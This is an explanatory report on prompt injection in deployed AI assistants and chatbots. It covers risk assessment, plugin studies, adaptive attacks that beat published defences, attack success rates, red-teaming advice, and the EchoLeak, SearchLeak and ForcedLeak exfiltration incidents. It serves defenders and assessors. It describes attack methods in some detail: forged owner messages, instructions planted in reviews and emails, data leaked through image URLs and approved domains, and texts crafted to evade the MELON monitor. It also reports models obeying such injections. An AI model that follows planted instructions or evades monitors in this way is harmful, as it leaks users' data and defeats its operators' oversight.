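Neither test gives the size of the possible loss. To estimate that, David C proposes assuming that the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. The assessor takes each tool in turn, imagines a hostile stranger operating it and writes down the worst result. For a refund tool, the assessor asks which orders the stranger could refund, for how much, how often and to whose account. The assessor then considers the tools together, since a customer lookup tool and an email tool that are harmless separately can be combined to send out the customer database.

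This rule also determines which safeguards to count. If the refund software rejects anything above $50, that limit counts because it also applies to a stranger using the software directly. An instruction telling the model never to refund more than $50 doesn't count, because the stranger has bypassed the model.

David C also cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A company that wouldn't let a member of the public use its email system shouldn't give a model access to that system while the model reads the public's emails.

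The worst-case rule is meant to estimate the impact of an attack, not its chance of succeeding. It is too pessimistic as a forecast, because a real attacker has to get the model to follow the injected instructions and may gain only partial control of a tool.

### Four deployments compared

The table applies these questions to four deployments. In this table, the public bot has no tools and answers from the company's website, and the CV screener reads one CV at a time and recommends whether to interview the candidate.

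| | Public question-answering bot | Support assistant with refunds | CV screener | Staff email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can supply text? | Any visitor, and anyone whose comments appear on the site | Any customer, and the authors of any attachments | Every candidate, and staff who use the screener | Anyone who can email the company |
| What private data can it reach? | None, if it has only public pages | Orders, addresses and account details | The candidate's CV | The mailbox, and often shared files |
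| What can it send or change? | Its reply | Its reply, refunds and account records | A recommendation | Emails, including forwarded and deleted ones |
| Does it have the lethal trifecta? | No | Yes, if it can look up other customers | No | Yes |
| Does it pass the Rule of Two? | Yes | No | Yes, unless its recommendation takes effect automatically | No |
| What is the worst case? | False promises in the company's name | Refunds up to whatever limit the software enforces, and theft of every record within reach | Unsuitable candidates take the interview places | An outsider gets the mailbox, and colleagues get fraudulent emails from a real address |

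The support assistant's exposure depends heavily on which orders its lookup tool can return. The attacker is often the customer in the conversation, who can receive stolen data in the assistant's ordinary replies. If the tool accepts any order number, a customer can try to talk the assistant into revealing a stranger's address. But when the software returns only the logged-in customer's orders, the assistant has no other customer's data to reveal, though refunds remain at risk either way.

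### Losses without any tools

The public bot passes both tests, and it has no tools that an attacker could use under the worst-case rule. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes text-only systems as having limited direct side effects. The indirect effects can still be expensive because customers and staff act on what a bot writes.

One such effect is a promise the company never meant to make. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested whether customers could talk a service bot into unauthorised concessions. Zhang wrote 100 attack messages across ten kinds of service, including airline support, and sent them to five models that had no tools and no access to outside information. Two of the five models scored every reply, including their own, from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as a successful attack. Airline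 support was the easiest to exploit. The most consistently effective technique was to split a request into harmless-looking pieces and have the bot combine them.

When a bot agrees to an improper refund in this way, no money has moved yet, but the company must either pay or face a dispute with a customer who has the bot's agreement in writing. Zhang scored only the first reply, and no real company had to decide whether to pay, so the test shows that bots can be talked into promises but doesn't measure what those promises cost.

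Prompt injection can also cause wrong decisions. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models as CV screeners. When a CV contained an instruction to the screener, the models complied about 96% of the time in the worst conditions. Clear permission rules and separation of the CV from the instructions brought this below 6%. The study also tested requests from staff who had no authority to change the hiring rules, such as a recruiter asking the screener to waive a required qualification. The same kind of controls reduced compliance from about 65% to 1%. Many assessments would leave these staff out because they are insiders.

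Roy and colleagues also found that a model's decision often didn't match the reasons it gave. An attack could distort the reasons even when the decision stayed the same, so a manager who only reads the explanations may not notice the attack.

A list of what a model can send or change should include its answers and say who relies on them. A manipulated recommendation does little harm if a recruiter reads every CV anyway, but if the recruiter reads only the CVs that the model approves, all other applicants are in practice rejected.

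### Chatbot plugins on more than 10,000 websites

*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Santa Barbara, is the largest study of what deployed customer chatbots expose. It covers 17 plugins, ready-made add-ons that let a website owner install a chatbot without programming it. Seven work with the website software WordPress and ten with any site. To pick the seven, the researchers searched the WordPress marketplace and removed from the 116 results any plugin that had fewer than 50 installations, didn't use a language model or wouldn't run in their laboratory. They found the other ten through search engines and blog posts.

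The researchers then looked for traces of these plugins in a public archive of web pages from August 2024, which covers 38.3 million domains. They found traces on 10,417 sites, and by April 2025 the number had risen to 17,474. A trace in a page's code doesn't prove that the chatbot works. Of 200 sites they checked at random, only 125 had a chatbot that answered, which suggests about 6,500 working chatbots in the August 2024 sample.

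Kaya and colleagues excluded large enterprise platforms such as Zendesk, Tidio and Intercom, which they considered generally less prone to the flaws under study but did not test. The results mainly describe small organisations, although some universities, local governments and international airports use the plugins too.

#### Forged conversations

A language model doesn't remember a conversation between messages, so the software has to supply the earlier messages each time. Eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 sites, took this history from the visitor's browser without checking it was genuine. A visitor with some technical skill could make it look as if the chatbot had already agreed to something. In seven of the eight, the visitor could also add instructions that appeared to come from the site's owner. Vendors train models to give the owner's instructions priority over a visitor's,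 and a forged message exploits that training.

Forging the conversation history made attacks three to eight times as successful at producing unintended behaviour. In tests on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin, chatbots revealed their confidential instructions 1% of the time when the researchers just asked for them, and 56% of the time when the researchers forged a message from the site owner. None of the affected plugins showed the forged messages in the owner's dashboard.

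#### Reviews that reach the model

Fifteen plugins could gather text from the owner's website to help the chatbot answer questions, but they didn't separate the owner's product descriptions from customers' reviews. Anyone who could post a review could therefore plant an instruction that the chatbot might follow weeks later while answering someone else's question. Seven plugins made this worse by giving the gathered text the same status as the owner's instructions.

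To see how many shops were already exposed, Kaya and colleagues randomly picked 100 online shops with working chatbots, all of which used the most popular plugin. Of these, 36 displayed customer reviews or comments, and the researchers asked each of their chatbots about specific complaints. Thirteen gave details they could only have taken from reviews, so the study reports that about 13% of the 100 shops were exposed. That figure applies only to shops using this plugin. It may well be too low even for them, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss customers.

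The researchers showed that reviews reached the model, but for ethical reasons they planted nothing on real sites. The finding doesn't mean that anyone had attacked these shops.

#### What strict instructions stopped

Many owners rely on written instructions to keep a chatbot on its task. About 97% of the instructions the researchers extracted from live sites told the chatbot to refuse questions outside its role. To measure how much such instructions help, they built a copy of a water bottle shop and tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with three sets of instructions. One set was weak, another banned unrelated tasks, and the strictest also banned programming by name.

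Both stricter sets stopped ordinary visitors from getting the chatbot to write computer code, which would have let them use a model at the shop's expense. The sets were less reliable against forged messages. Only the OpenAI models accepted messages forged to look like the owner's partway through a conversation, and on those models such messages still succeeded 24% of the time against the strictest set.

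Strict instructions did nothing to protect the tools. The researchers gave the chatbot a tool that notifies staff on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and tried to make it post a suspicious link to the whole company. Attempts made through ordinary visitor messages succeeded about 37% of the time on average under all three sets of instructions. They succeeded every time against the Google models and almost never against the OpenAI models. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting lesson is that an instruction to stay on topic doesn't teach a chatbot to use its tools safely, and an attack on a tool can look entirely on topic.

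Big vendors don't always write much better instructions. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, analysed 407 sets of instructions from 62 vendors, most of them leaked. Only about 0.2% of the words explicitly dealt with the boundary between instructions and untrusted text. In a representative subset, 35 vendors had some defence against injection, but most of those vendors only told the model to keep its instructions secret, which doesn't stop an unauthorised refund. The researchers sorted the text with a simple automated method and warn that all their figures are rough.

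Tools have also become more common on small sites. The most popular plugin began to support them in February 2025. By April, 144 of its chatbots had tools switched on, and 42 of those used tools their site owners had built. Leaked descriptions suggested that some could look up orders or help recover passwords. An assessment made before a chatbot had tools would no longer have been accurate after they were switched on.

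#### How the plugin makers responded

Kaya and colleagues told the makers of all eight plugins about the forged conversations in October 2024, and four replied within three days. The maker of the most popular plugin had fixed the flaw by December, which protected roughly half of the 8,000 sites. Another maker said some customers' workflows depend on modifying messages. It left the flaw in place but added a warning in the logs. The rest didn't reply or hadn't acted by the time of the study. By April 2025, the seven plugins without a fix were on about 5,700 sites.

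The researchers also warned the makers of two leading plugins about the risk from reviews, and neither acted. A small business is unlikely to find such flaws by trying out its own chatbot, so it needs to ask the plugin's maker where the conversation history is stored and which parts of the site the chatbot reads.

### Inputs that assessments miss

Companies usually remember the chat box. They are more likely to miss text that reaches the model by another route, often because it seems to come from the company itself:

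- **Website content.** Besides reviews, Kaya and colleagues mention social media feeds, guest blog posts, community wikis and customers' support threads, all of which a plugin may gather automatically.
- **Attachments.** A customer's receipt or a supplier's invoice can contain text that people can't see but the model can read.
- **Calendar invitations.** An outsider can write the title and description, and an assistant may read them when someone asks about the day's meetings.
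- **The output of other tools.** An order lookup may return a delivery note that the customer wrote, and a web search returns pages written by strangers. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) counts tool outputs as untrusted alongside emails and web pages.
- **Saved memory.** A planted instruction that an agent stores can affect later tasks or other users, as OpenAI's guide warns.
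- **Add-on skills.** These are packaged workflows that a company installs to teach an agent a task. *AgentTrap* (2026) points out that skills from third parties shape what the model believes it should do, so whoever writes one has more influence than the author of an ordinary document.

Documents from colleagues are especially easy to overlook. Willison describes an attack that Håkon Måløy found on Copilot in Microsoft Word. Hidden instructions in a source document could make Copilot alter the document an employee was writing and copy the same instructions into it. A colleague who later used that document as a source could spread them further. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before Måløy published, but no available fix covered the whole class of attack. An assistant that reads only files from trusted colleagues could still take in a stranger's text, so an assessor should ask who could have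 written any part of a document as well as who sent it.

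## Measuring how often attacks succeed

Testers estimate how likely an attack is to work, which the worst-case rule does not address, by attacking a system themselves and measuring the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This share is called the attack success rate. OpenAI and Anthropic publish such rates for their main models, and security companies publish others. Published rates for indirect injection against a single model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, range from 0.21% to 8.5% because the tests differ so much.

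### How a test works

To test the support assistant that looks up orders and issues refunds, the tester sets up a copy with invented customers and gives it an ordinary task, such as telling a customer when a parcel will arrive. The tester also plants text where the assistant will read it during the task, perhaps in the delivery note that the order lookup returns. The attacker's goal might be a refund on an order that doesn't qualify for one. After the run, the tester looks for that refund in the copy's payment log, then repeats the test with other tasks, planted texts and goals.

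A refund is easy to check because the log shows whether it was issued. For a similarly simple check, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three invented credentials in a model's instructions, tried to extract them, and had a program search every reply for the exact text. Other goals require judgement, such as deciding whether a reply amounts to a promise. Testers often leave that to a second model, as Zhang did when testing for improper concessions. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, warn that an attack can also fool the judging model, and they confirmed all their own successful attacks by hand.

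The success rate also depends on whether the tester counts attempts or tasks. Suppose a tester attacks each of 50 tasks ten times, and ten of the 500 attempts succeed, each on a different task. The success rate is then 2% of attempts and 20% of tasks.

Some researchers count how many models fail at least once. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) had an AI agent, steered by a researcher, try to talk 363 models into revealing a secret code. It got the code at least once from 296 of them. This count doesn't distinguish a model that leaks constantly from one that leaks once in 500 attempts. Of the other 67 models, 50 were still in the queue and the team had discarded 17, so none had been recorded as resisting the attack.

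### Fixed lists of attacks

The easiest test is to replay a list of attacks that worked on earlier models. It is quick and uses the same attacks on every model. But developers can see the list too, and may build defences that stop those attacks without stopping new ones.

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences with adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence. Two of the defences were mainly against jailbreaks and the rest against prompt injection. For most of them, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

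The team used four kinds of attacker. Each repeatedly proposed texts, checked how close the system came to the goal, and revised the most promising ones. The first worked out its revisions from the model's internal numbers, an approach the team found unreliable. The second was a language model the team trained by rewarding successful attacks. The third was a search program that used a language model to rewrite the best texts so far. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online competition.

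Two of the defences change only the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Attacks from a standard fixed list had succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the search program succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. A third defence, MetaSecAlign, trains the model on example attacks. The fixed list succeeded against it 2% of the time, and the search program 96%. Four of the defences were filters, and the search program got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

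MELON, another of the 12 defences, runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from planted text and not from the user. The search program beat this defence 76% of the time without any information about how MELON worked. When given that information, the program wrote texts that instructed the model to behave normally if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

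The search program succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

These results don't show that an ordinary fraudster has a 90% chance of success. The team gave its attackers a lot of computing power and, in the tests against filters, let them see the filter's confidence score, which a stranger emailing a company would not see. It tested whether each defence could be broken, without trying to measure how hard that was. The team also accepts that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. But the near-zero success rate on a fixed list of attacks proved almost useless for predicting how often an attacker who adapts would succeed.

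Even an adaptive test can be too short. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking AI systems, ran an automated attacker against several common defences. After 250 attacks on each, five defences that relied on the model had leaked at most part of what they were protecting. When the researchers continued, the weakest of the five leaked nearly everything after about 390 attacks and the strongest after about 2,770. The attacker would make almost no progress for hundreds of attempts and then break through in a single round, so there was little warning.

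One defence in that study, a deterministic control, never leaked in 15,000 attacks, whether used alone or combined with the others. It is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the model's instructions. This is a good way to stop exact copies, but the test couldn't show whether disguised ones got out, because the researchers counted a leak only when a reply contained such text. A credential spelled backwards would have passed both the filter and the scoring.

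### Rates for models in use in late 2026

Developers publish most of their own figures in system cards, the documents on capabilities and safety tests that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two results for indirect injection. In OpenAI's own test, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so these attacks may have resembled those in Astra's training more closely than an outside attacker's would. The other result comes from Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, which used 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed with OpenAI's safeguards switched on.

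GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of Astra, did less well on OpenAI's test. Its defense score of 97.13% implies that 2.87% of attacks succeeded, about 14 times Astra's rate (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's June system card for Claude Fable 5, which reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. The meaning of that rate depends heavily on whether it is a percentage of attempts or of scenarios. If 0.41% of attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, 200 of them would break a scenario 56% of the time. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios that ever broke, the model is close to immune on that test. Anthropic has since upgraded the model twice, most recently in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

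PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark covers 22 models, including Fable 5.2 and two versions of Google's Gemini 4. PromptArmor, which sells services for managing AI risk, took office tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and added attacks modelled on ones its own researchers had found.

| Model | Who ran the test | Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
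|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Indirect injection by GPT-Red | Averaged per attempt | Unclear | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, reported by Cross | Indirect injection | Averaged per attempt | Unclear | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, published by OpenAI | Coding, tool use and operating a computer | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, reported by Digital Applied | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | Unclear | 0.41% |
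| Gemini 4 Carbon | PromptArmor (vendor) | Office tasks | Apparently 5 runs per case | Unclear | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | PromptArmor (vendor) | Office tasks | Apparently 5 runs per case | Unclear | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | PromptArmor (vendor) | Office tasks | Apparently 5 runs per case | Unclear | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | PromptArmor (vendor) | Office tasks | Apparently 5 runs per case | Unclear | 10.0% ± 4.2 |

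PromptArmor advertises its benchmark as having the highest attack success rates on leading models, which gives it a reason to favour attacks that work. The results may still be correct, but they probably describe a fairly strong set of attacks. The sample is also small. The percentages are consistent with about 210 runs per model. If those were 42 cases run five times each, the real uncertainty would be larger than the published margins, because repeated runs of the same case tend to agree.

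The measured success rate of attacks can depend more on the test than on the model. Opus 5 withstood every attack in Anthropic's browser test, but attacks succeeded against it 10.0% of the time on PromptArmor's office tasks. Older models do much worse there. Attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.4% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.5.

### When the attacker tries again

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If every try has the same chance $p$ of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

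$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred tries succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. At 0.21%, Astra's rate on OpenAI's own test, an attacker would have an even chance after about 330 tries and an 88% chance after 1,000. A short program could send 1,000 messages to a public chat in an afternoon if nothing limited it.

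Real attacks don't follow the formula closely. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, operating a computer through its screen without safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Under the formula, the success rate would pass 78% at the eighth attempt and reach nearly 100% long before the 200th, but the reported rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%.

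The likely reason is that scenarios differ. Imagine ten tasks, one of which falls to every attack while the other nine never do. The average success rate is 10%, and after a hundred tries at each task the attacker has still broken only one in ten. The formula, given a $p$ of 10%, would predict nearly all of them. More generally, if task $i$ has its own chance $p_i$ and the average of these is $\bar{p}$, then for $n$ tasks

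$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^k \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar{p})^k$$

The left side is the share of tasks the attacker can expect to break, and the right side is the formula's estimate of that share, based only on the average success rate. The formula therefore overstates the danger when some tasks resist every attack. But if a company's own task is the weak one, the average understates its risk on every try.

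Tries can also affect one another in ways that help the attacker. An attacker learns from each refusal, so a later try may be much more likely to succeed than the first, as in the sudden breakthroughs that Deep and colleagues recorded. Reusing a text that works makes an even bigger difference. At 1% per try, a thousand independent tries would yield about ten successes. An attacker who finds a reliable text on the hundredth try and keeps using it could have about 900. The formula gives the chance of a first success but can't be used to estimate how many will follow.

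An attacker may also practise on a rough copy of a shop's assistant, since anyone can buy access to the leading models. The shop's logs would then show only the attack that worked. Learning is harder with indirect injection, because someone who plants text in an email often can't see what the assistant did with it. But the human competitors in Nasr and colleagues' study succeeded even when they had little feedback.

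### What a buyer can infer from a published rate

Published rates are most useful for comparing models on the same test. Attacks succeeded less often on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three tests that covered both: 0.21% versus 3.77% in OpenAI's own test, 8.5% versus 27.0% in Gray Swan's, and 7.6% versus 33.3% in PromptArmor's. A buyer can be fairly confident that moving from Sol to Astra makes attacks less likely to succeed. The size of the improvement is less certain, because it was about eighteenfold in OpenAI's test and only three- or fourfold in the other two. Small differences are weak evidence that one model is safer than another. For example, PromptArmor's margins of error for Astra and Fable 5.2 overlap too much to establish which is safer.

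High success rates are also more informative than low ones. If attacks often succeed on a system like the buyer's, the buyer knows that such systems are vulnerable. A low rate shows only that these particular attackers mostly failed in the time they had.

No published rate gives the chance that an attacker will break into the buyer's own system. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about OpenAI's percentages, which are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments. To estimate that chance, a buyer also needs to know how often attackers will try. A public chat that receives 2,000 attacks a day at a success rate of 0.1% averages two successful ones daily, while an internal tool that nobody attacks has none, even at a success rate of 10%.

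The vendor's test may also not cover the attacks that concern the buyer. Gray Swan's attackers used only indirect injection, aiming at harms such as data theft and unauthorised transactions. A shop worried about customers talking its assistant into refunds would learn more from OpenAI's test of direct injection, in which Astra resisted 99.99% of the time. But if the shop tells its assistant to refund "reasonable" complaints, a customer can get a refund without any injection by inventing a complaint, even if the model follows its instructions perfectly.

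Success rates also depend on safeguards, which a vendor may include in one product and leave out of another. In the screen-operating test of Opus 4.6, safeguards cut the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. A buyer should find out whether its contract includes them.

### Testing the real system

For these reasons a company has to attack its own deployment, which security staff call red-teaming. The test should cover the whole system, with the same model, instructions, tools, filters and limits as the live version, but with invented records and no real money. The testers should try to cause the worst cases the company has already written down, by planting text in the inputs it has listed. If the system runs on an outside provider's model, the company should tell the provider about the test, as Nasr and colleagues did.

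They also recommend giving human attackers the details of any defences. A determined outsider may work these details out, and a defence that only works while it is secret is weak. Staff who handle refunds every day make good testers because they know which stories customers tell. The attackers should also try other languages. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues eventually extracted 300 codes, including four from models outside their original list, and 170 of the 300 involved a switch out of English, most often into French.

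To be 95% confident that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a company needs about 3,000 attempts without a success, by the same reasoning as for the clean record of 10,000 conversations. Each goal needs its own 3,000 attempts, since spreading 3,000 over 30 goals leaves only 100 for each. The estimate holds only if future attackers are no better than the testers. A company can also base the number of attempts on how many a real attacker could make. If the software suspends an account after 20 refused refund requests and opening a new account requires a phone number, a tester can work out what a few thousand attempts would cost a fraudster. For an open chat with no limits, the company should assume that attackers can make more attempts than its testing budget allows.

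Testers should record the overall success rate of attacks and how many attempts the first success took. A system that first failed on the 3,000th attempt would have kept out a customer trying a few attacks out of boredom, whereas one that failed on the third would not.

A filter also needs testing on harmless messages. Suppose a company has a million conversations a year, of which 100 contain an attack, and its filter catches 90% of attacks while flagging 1% of ordinary conversations. It will raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If each alarm ends the conversation, the filter turns away about 10,000 honest customers to stop 90 attackers. A stricter filter could catch more attacks, but Nasr and colleagues found that many successful ones look so ordinary that catching them would mean flagging many more harmless messages. The company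 can estimate its number of false alarms before launch by running a month of genuine conversations through the filter.

Models can also become safer by becoming less useful. The security vendor Reco attacked two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and gave them nearly identical safety scores. But Fable 5 returned an empty reply 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8, which tended to explain what it had spotted and why it was declining. The attack success rate alone doesn't show this difference. A customer who forwards a supplier's email containing a planted instruction has done nothing wrong and still needs an answer. The test should therefore record both whether the attack failed and whether the assistant finished the customer's task. It should also include many tasks with no attack, run with and without the safeguards.

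A result holds only for the system that the company tested, so the company needs to test again when it changes the model, the instructions or the tools. Even a seemingly minor switch within one model family can make a large difference, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol shows. Astra's September figures also don't cover its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's practice with jailbreaks is a sensible one to follow: it reruns the attacks that worked in earlier rounds and also has automated attackers look for new ones. Rerunning the old attacks quickly shows whether something has got worse, but a system that resists them may still be vulnerable to attacks that aren't on the list.

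The model can also change without the deployer choosing it. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for models already on sale may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. A deployer should ask the vendor whether it can stay on a fixed version. If it can't, it should repeat a short test on a schedule, even when no one has announced an update.

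## What attacks on deployed systems have done

Tests show what attackers could do to a deployed system, but not how often anyone has harmed a company or its customers this way. Researchers have demonstrated flaws in live products, which proves that attacks were possible. People have also planted text where a model might read it, which suggests that someone was willing to try. Neither proves that anyone lost anything, though a few attacks do have real victims. News coverage often fails to distinguish these kinds of evidence. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, for example, reports a theft in its headline but describes only a method that attackers could have used.

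### EchoLeak: one email to an office assistant

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a company that sold protection for AI systems, found that they could steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee a single email. They called the attack EchoLeak.

Copilot answers an employee's question by first retrieving relevant emails, files and chat messages and adding them to the prompt. An outsider who can't use Copilot can still get text into that prompt by emailing the employee. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack of this kind, in which the email had no effect until the employee asked about something it seemed relevant to. To make that more likely, the researchers wrote one long email with sections posing as guides to different workplace topics, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated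 the same instructions in each. The instructions told Copilot to take the most sensitive information in the prompt and add it to a web address on the attacker's server.

Microsoft had several safeguards against this, and the researchers got past them all. A filter screened incoming text for injections, but it missed the email, which addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common notation that puts the address on a separate line. The researchers used the same notation for an image, because a browser fetches images without waiting for a click. The last obstacle was the content security policy, a list of domains from which the browser may load images. A Microsoft Teams service on that list would fetch any address it received, so the browser sent the stolen data to Teams, and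 Teams passed it on to the attacker.

The filter failed because injections are hard to recognise, but the other gaps were ordinary web flaws, which developers know how to fix. An attacker could have used them to take anything in Copilot's prompt, including the conversation so far and any emails, files or Teams messages Copilot had retrieved to answer the question.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published it in June, and customers did not have to do anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft has also begun stripping such links and images from outside content before Copilot reads it.

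According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral report only that Microsoft had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw. Microsoft was well placed to check, because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service. A victim was not well placed to detect the attack, because the email told Copilot never to refer to it and, as Reddy and Gujral note, the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

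Reddy and Gujral also call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a live AI product. This description fits the demonstration, but they say private disclosure prevented harm, so EchoLeak does not belong on a list of attacks in which companies lost data.

### SearchLeak: one click on a Microsoft link

A year later, researchers at the data security company Varonis got data out of Copilot again, this time through its search page, where employees look through company emails and files (*SearchLeak*, 2026). The attacker only needed an employee to click a link. The page took its search query from the link's address, and Copilot followed any instructions it found there.

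The attacker's text therefore reached the model as the employee's own request. Training a model to give documents less authority than users doesn't help here, because nothing in the prompt shows that the employee didn't type the text. Filters for suspicious links were also unlikely to help, since the link led to a genuine Microsoft address.

In the demonstration, Copilot looked up an email and put its title into the address of an image. A Microsoft safeguard turned the code for such images into harmless plain text, but only after Copilot had finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the image. The content security policy allowed the request because it went to Bing. Bing's image search, running on Microsoft's servers, then fetched the attacker's address.

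Some services put one-time login codes in email subject lines, so a subject line alone can be enough to break into an account. Varonis warns that an attacker could also have accessed the text of emails, meeting notes and any indexed file the employee could open, such as salary data.

Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, as critical. The numerical scores were lower, at 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026). Such ratings describe severity, so a critical flaw may have no victims. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* says that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and that there were no reports of active exploitation.

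The list of approved domains that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing. Either Microsoft didn't check every service on that list for the weakness found in Teams, or it missed the weakness when it checked Bing.

### ForcedLeak: a sales agent and an expired domain

The security company Noma found a similar flaw in Agentforce, a Salesforce product for building sales, marketing and commerce agents. Many companies put a contact form on their website, and Salesforce saves each submission as a sales lead. In the attack, which Noma called ForcedLeak, a stranger hid instructions in a submission. When the agent later processed that lead for an employee, it also followed the hidden instructions to look up other leads' email addresses in the customer database and put them in an image's URL.

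Salesforce also had a list of approved domains, but one of them had expired. Willison describes how the researchers registered it and received the leaked data in their server logs. An attacker could have done the same without needing a flaw in any approved service.

Noma reported the ForcedLeak flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce took six weeks to fix it, according to the timeline in Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce recovered the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. These changes blocked the route by which data could leave, but did not make the model better at recognising injections.

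Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* adds that customers were advised to search their existing leads for unusual submissions. This was sensible, because fixing a flaw doesn't show whether anyone had already exploited it.

### Planted text on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched for planted injections in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, roughly equivalent to websites. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. Many pages that contain such phrases are only articles about prompt injection, so the researchers grouped matches that shared the same context and reviewed them by hand. They also used Censys and Shodan,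 two services that scan the internet for connected machines. They confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 total matches as instructions meant for an AI system.

The archive alone contained 12,075 of these injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Those pages belonged to 285 hosts. Even fewer people may be involved, because 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. One request for a story appears on 1,463 pages belonging to two hosts.

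The websites' operators placed 78% of the injections themselves, often in parts of a page that browsers don't display. They usually targeted the programs that copy web pages for AI companies. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by apparent aim, and some have more than one, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
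| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Requests for random numbers or endless nonsense |
| Protect content | 4,093 | Bans on reusing personal information or copyrighted text |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | Requests to include a telltale word in a reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Commands to drop the current task for another |
| Manipulate reputations | 1,521 | Requests to praise a product, cite a page or recommend a job candidate |
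| Steal data | 13 | Requests for the deployer's instructions or other secrets |

How many of these injections were harmful depends on whose interests count. An AI company whose crawler collects random numbers suffers a nuisance, but the website's owner may see that as fair protection. If harm means theft or sabotage, at most 1.1% of the injections were harmful. These are the 13 attempts to steal data and 157 disruptive injections that contained destructive commands, such as deleting files or database tables. Including attempts to manipulate reputations raises the share to about 11%. Only 48 injections promoted a job candidate, but most CVs never appear on the public web, so this is weak evidence of how many such injections reach an employer's CV screener.

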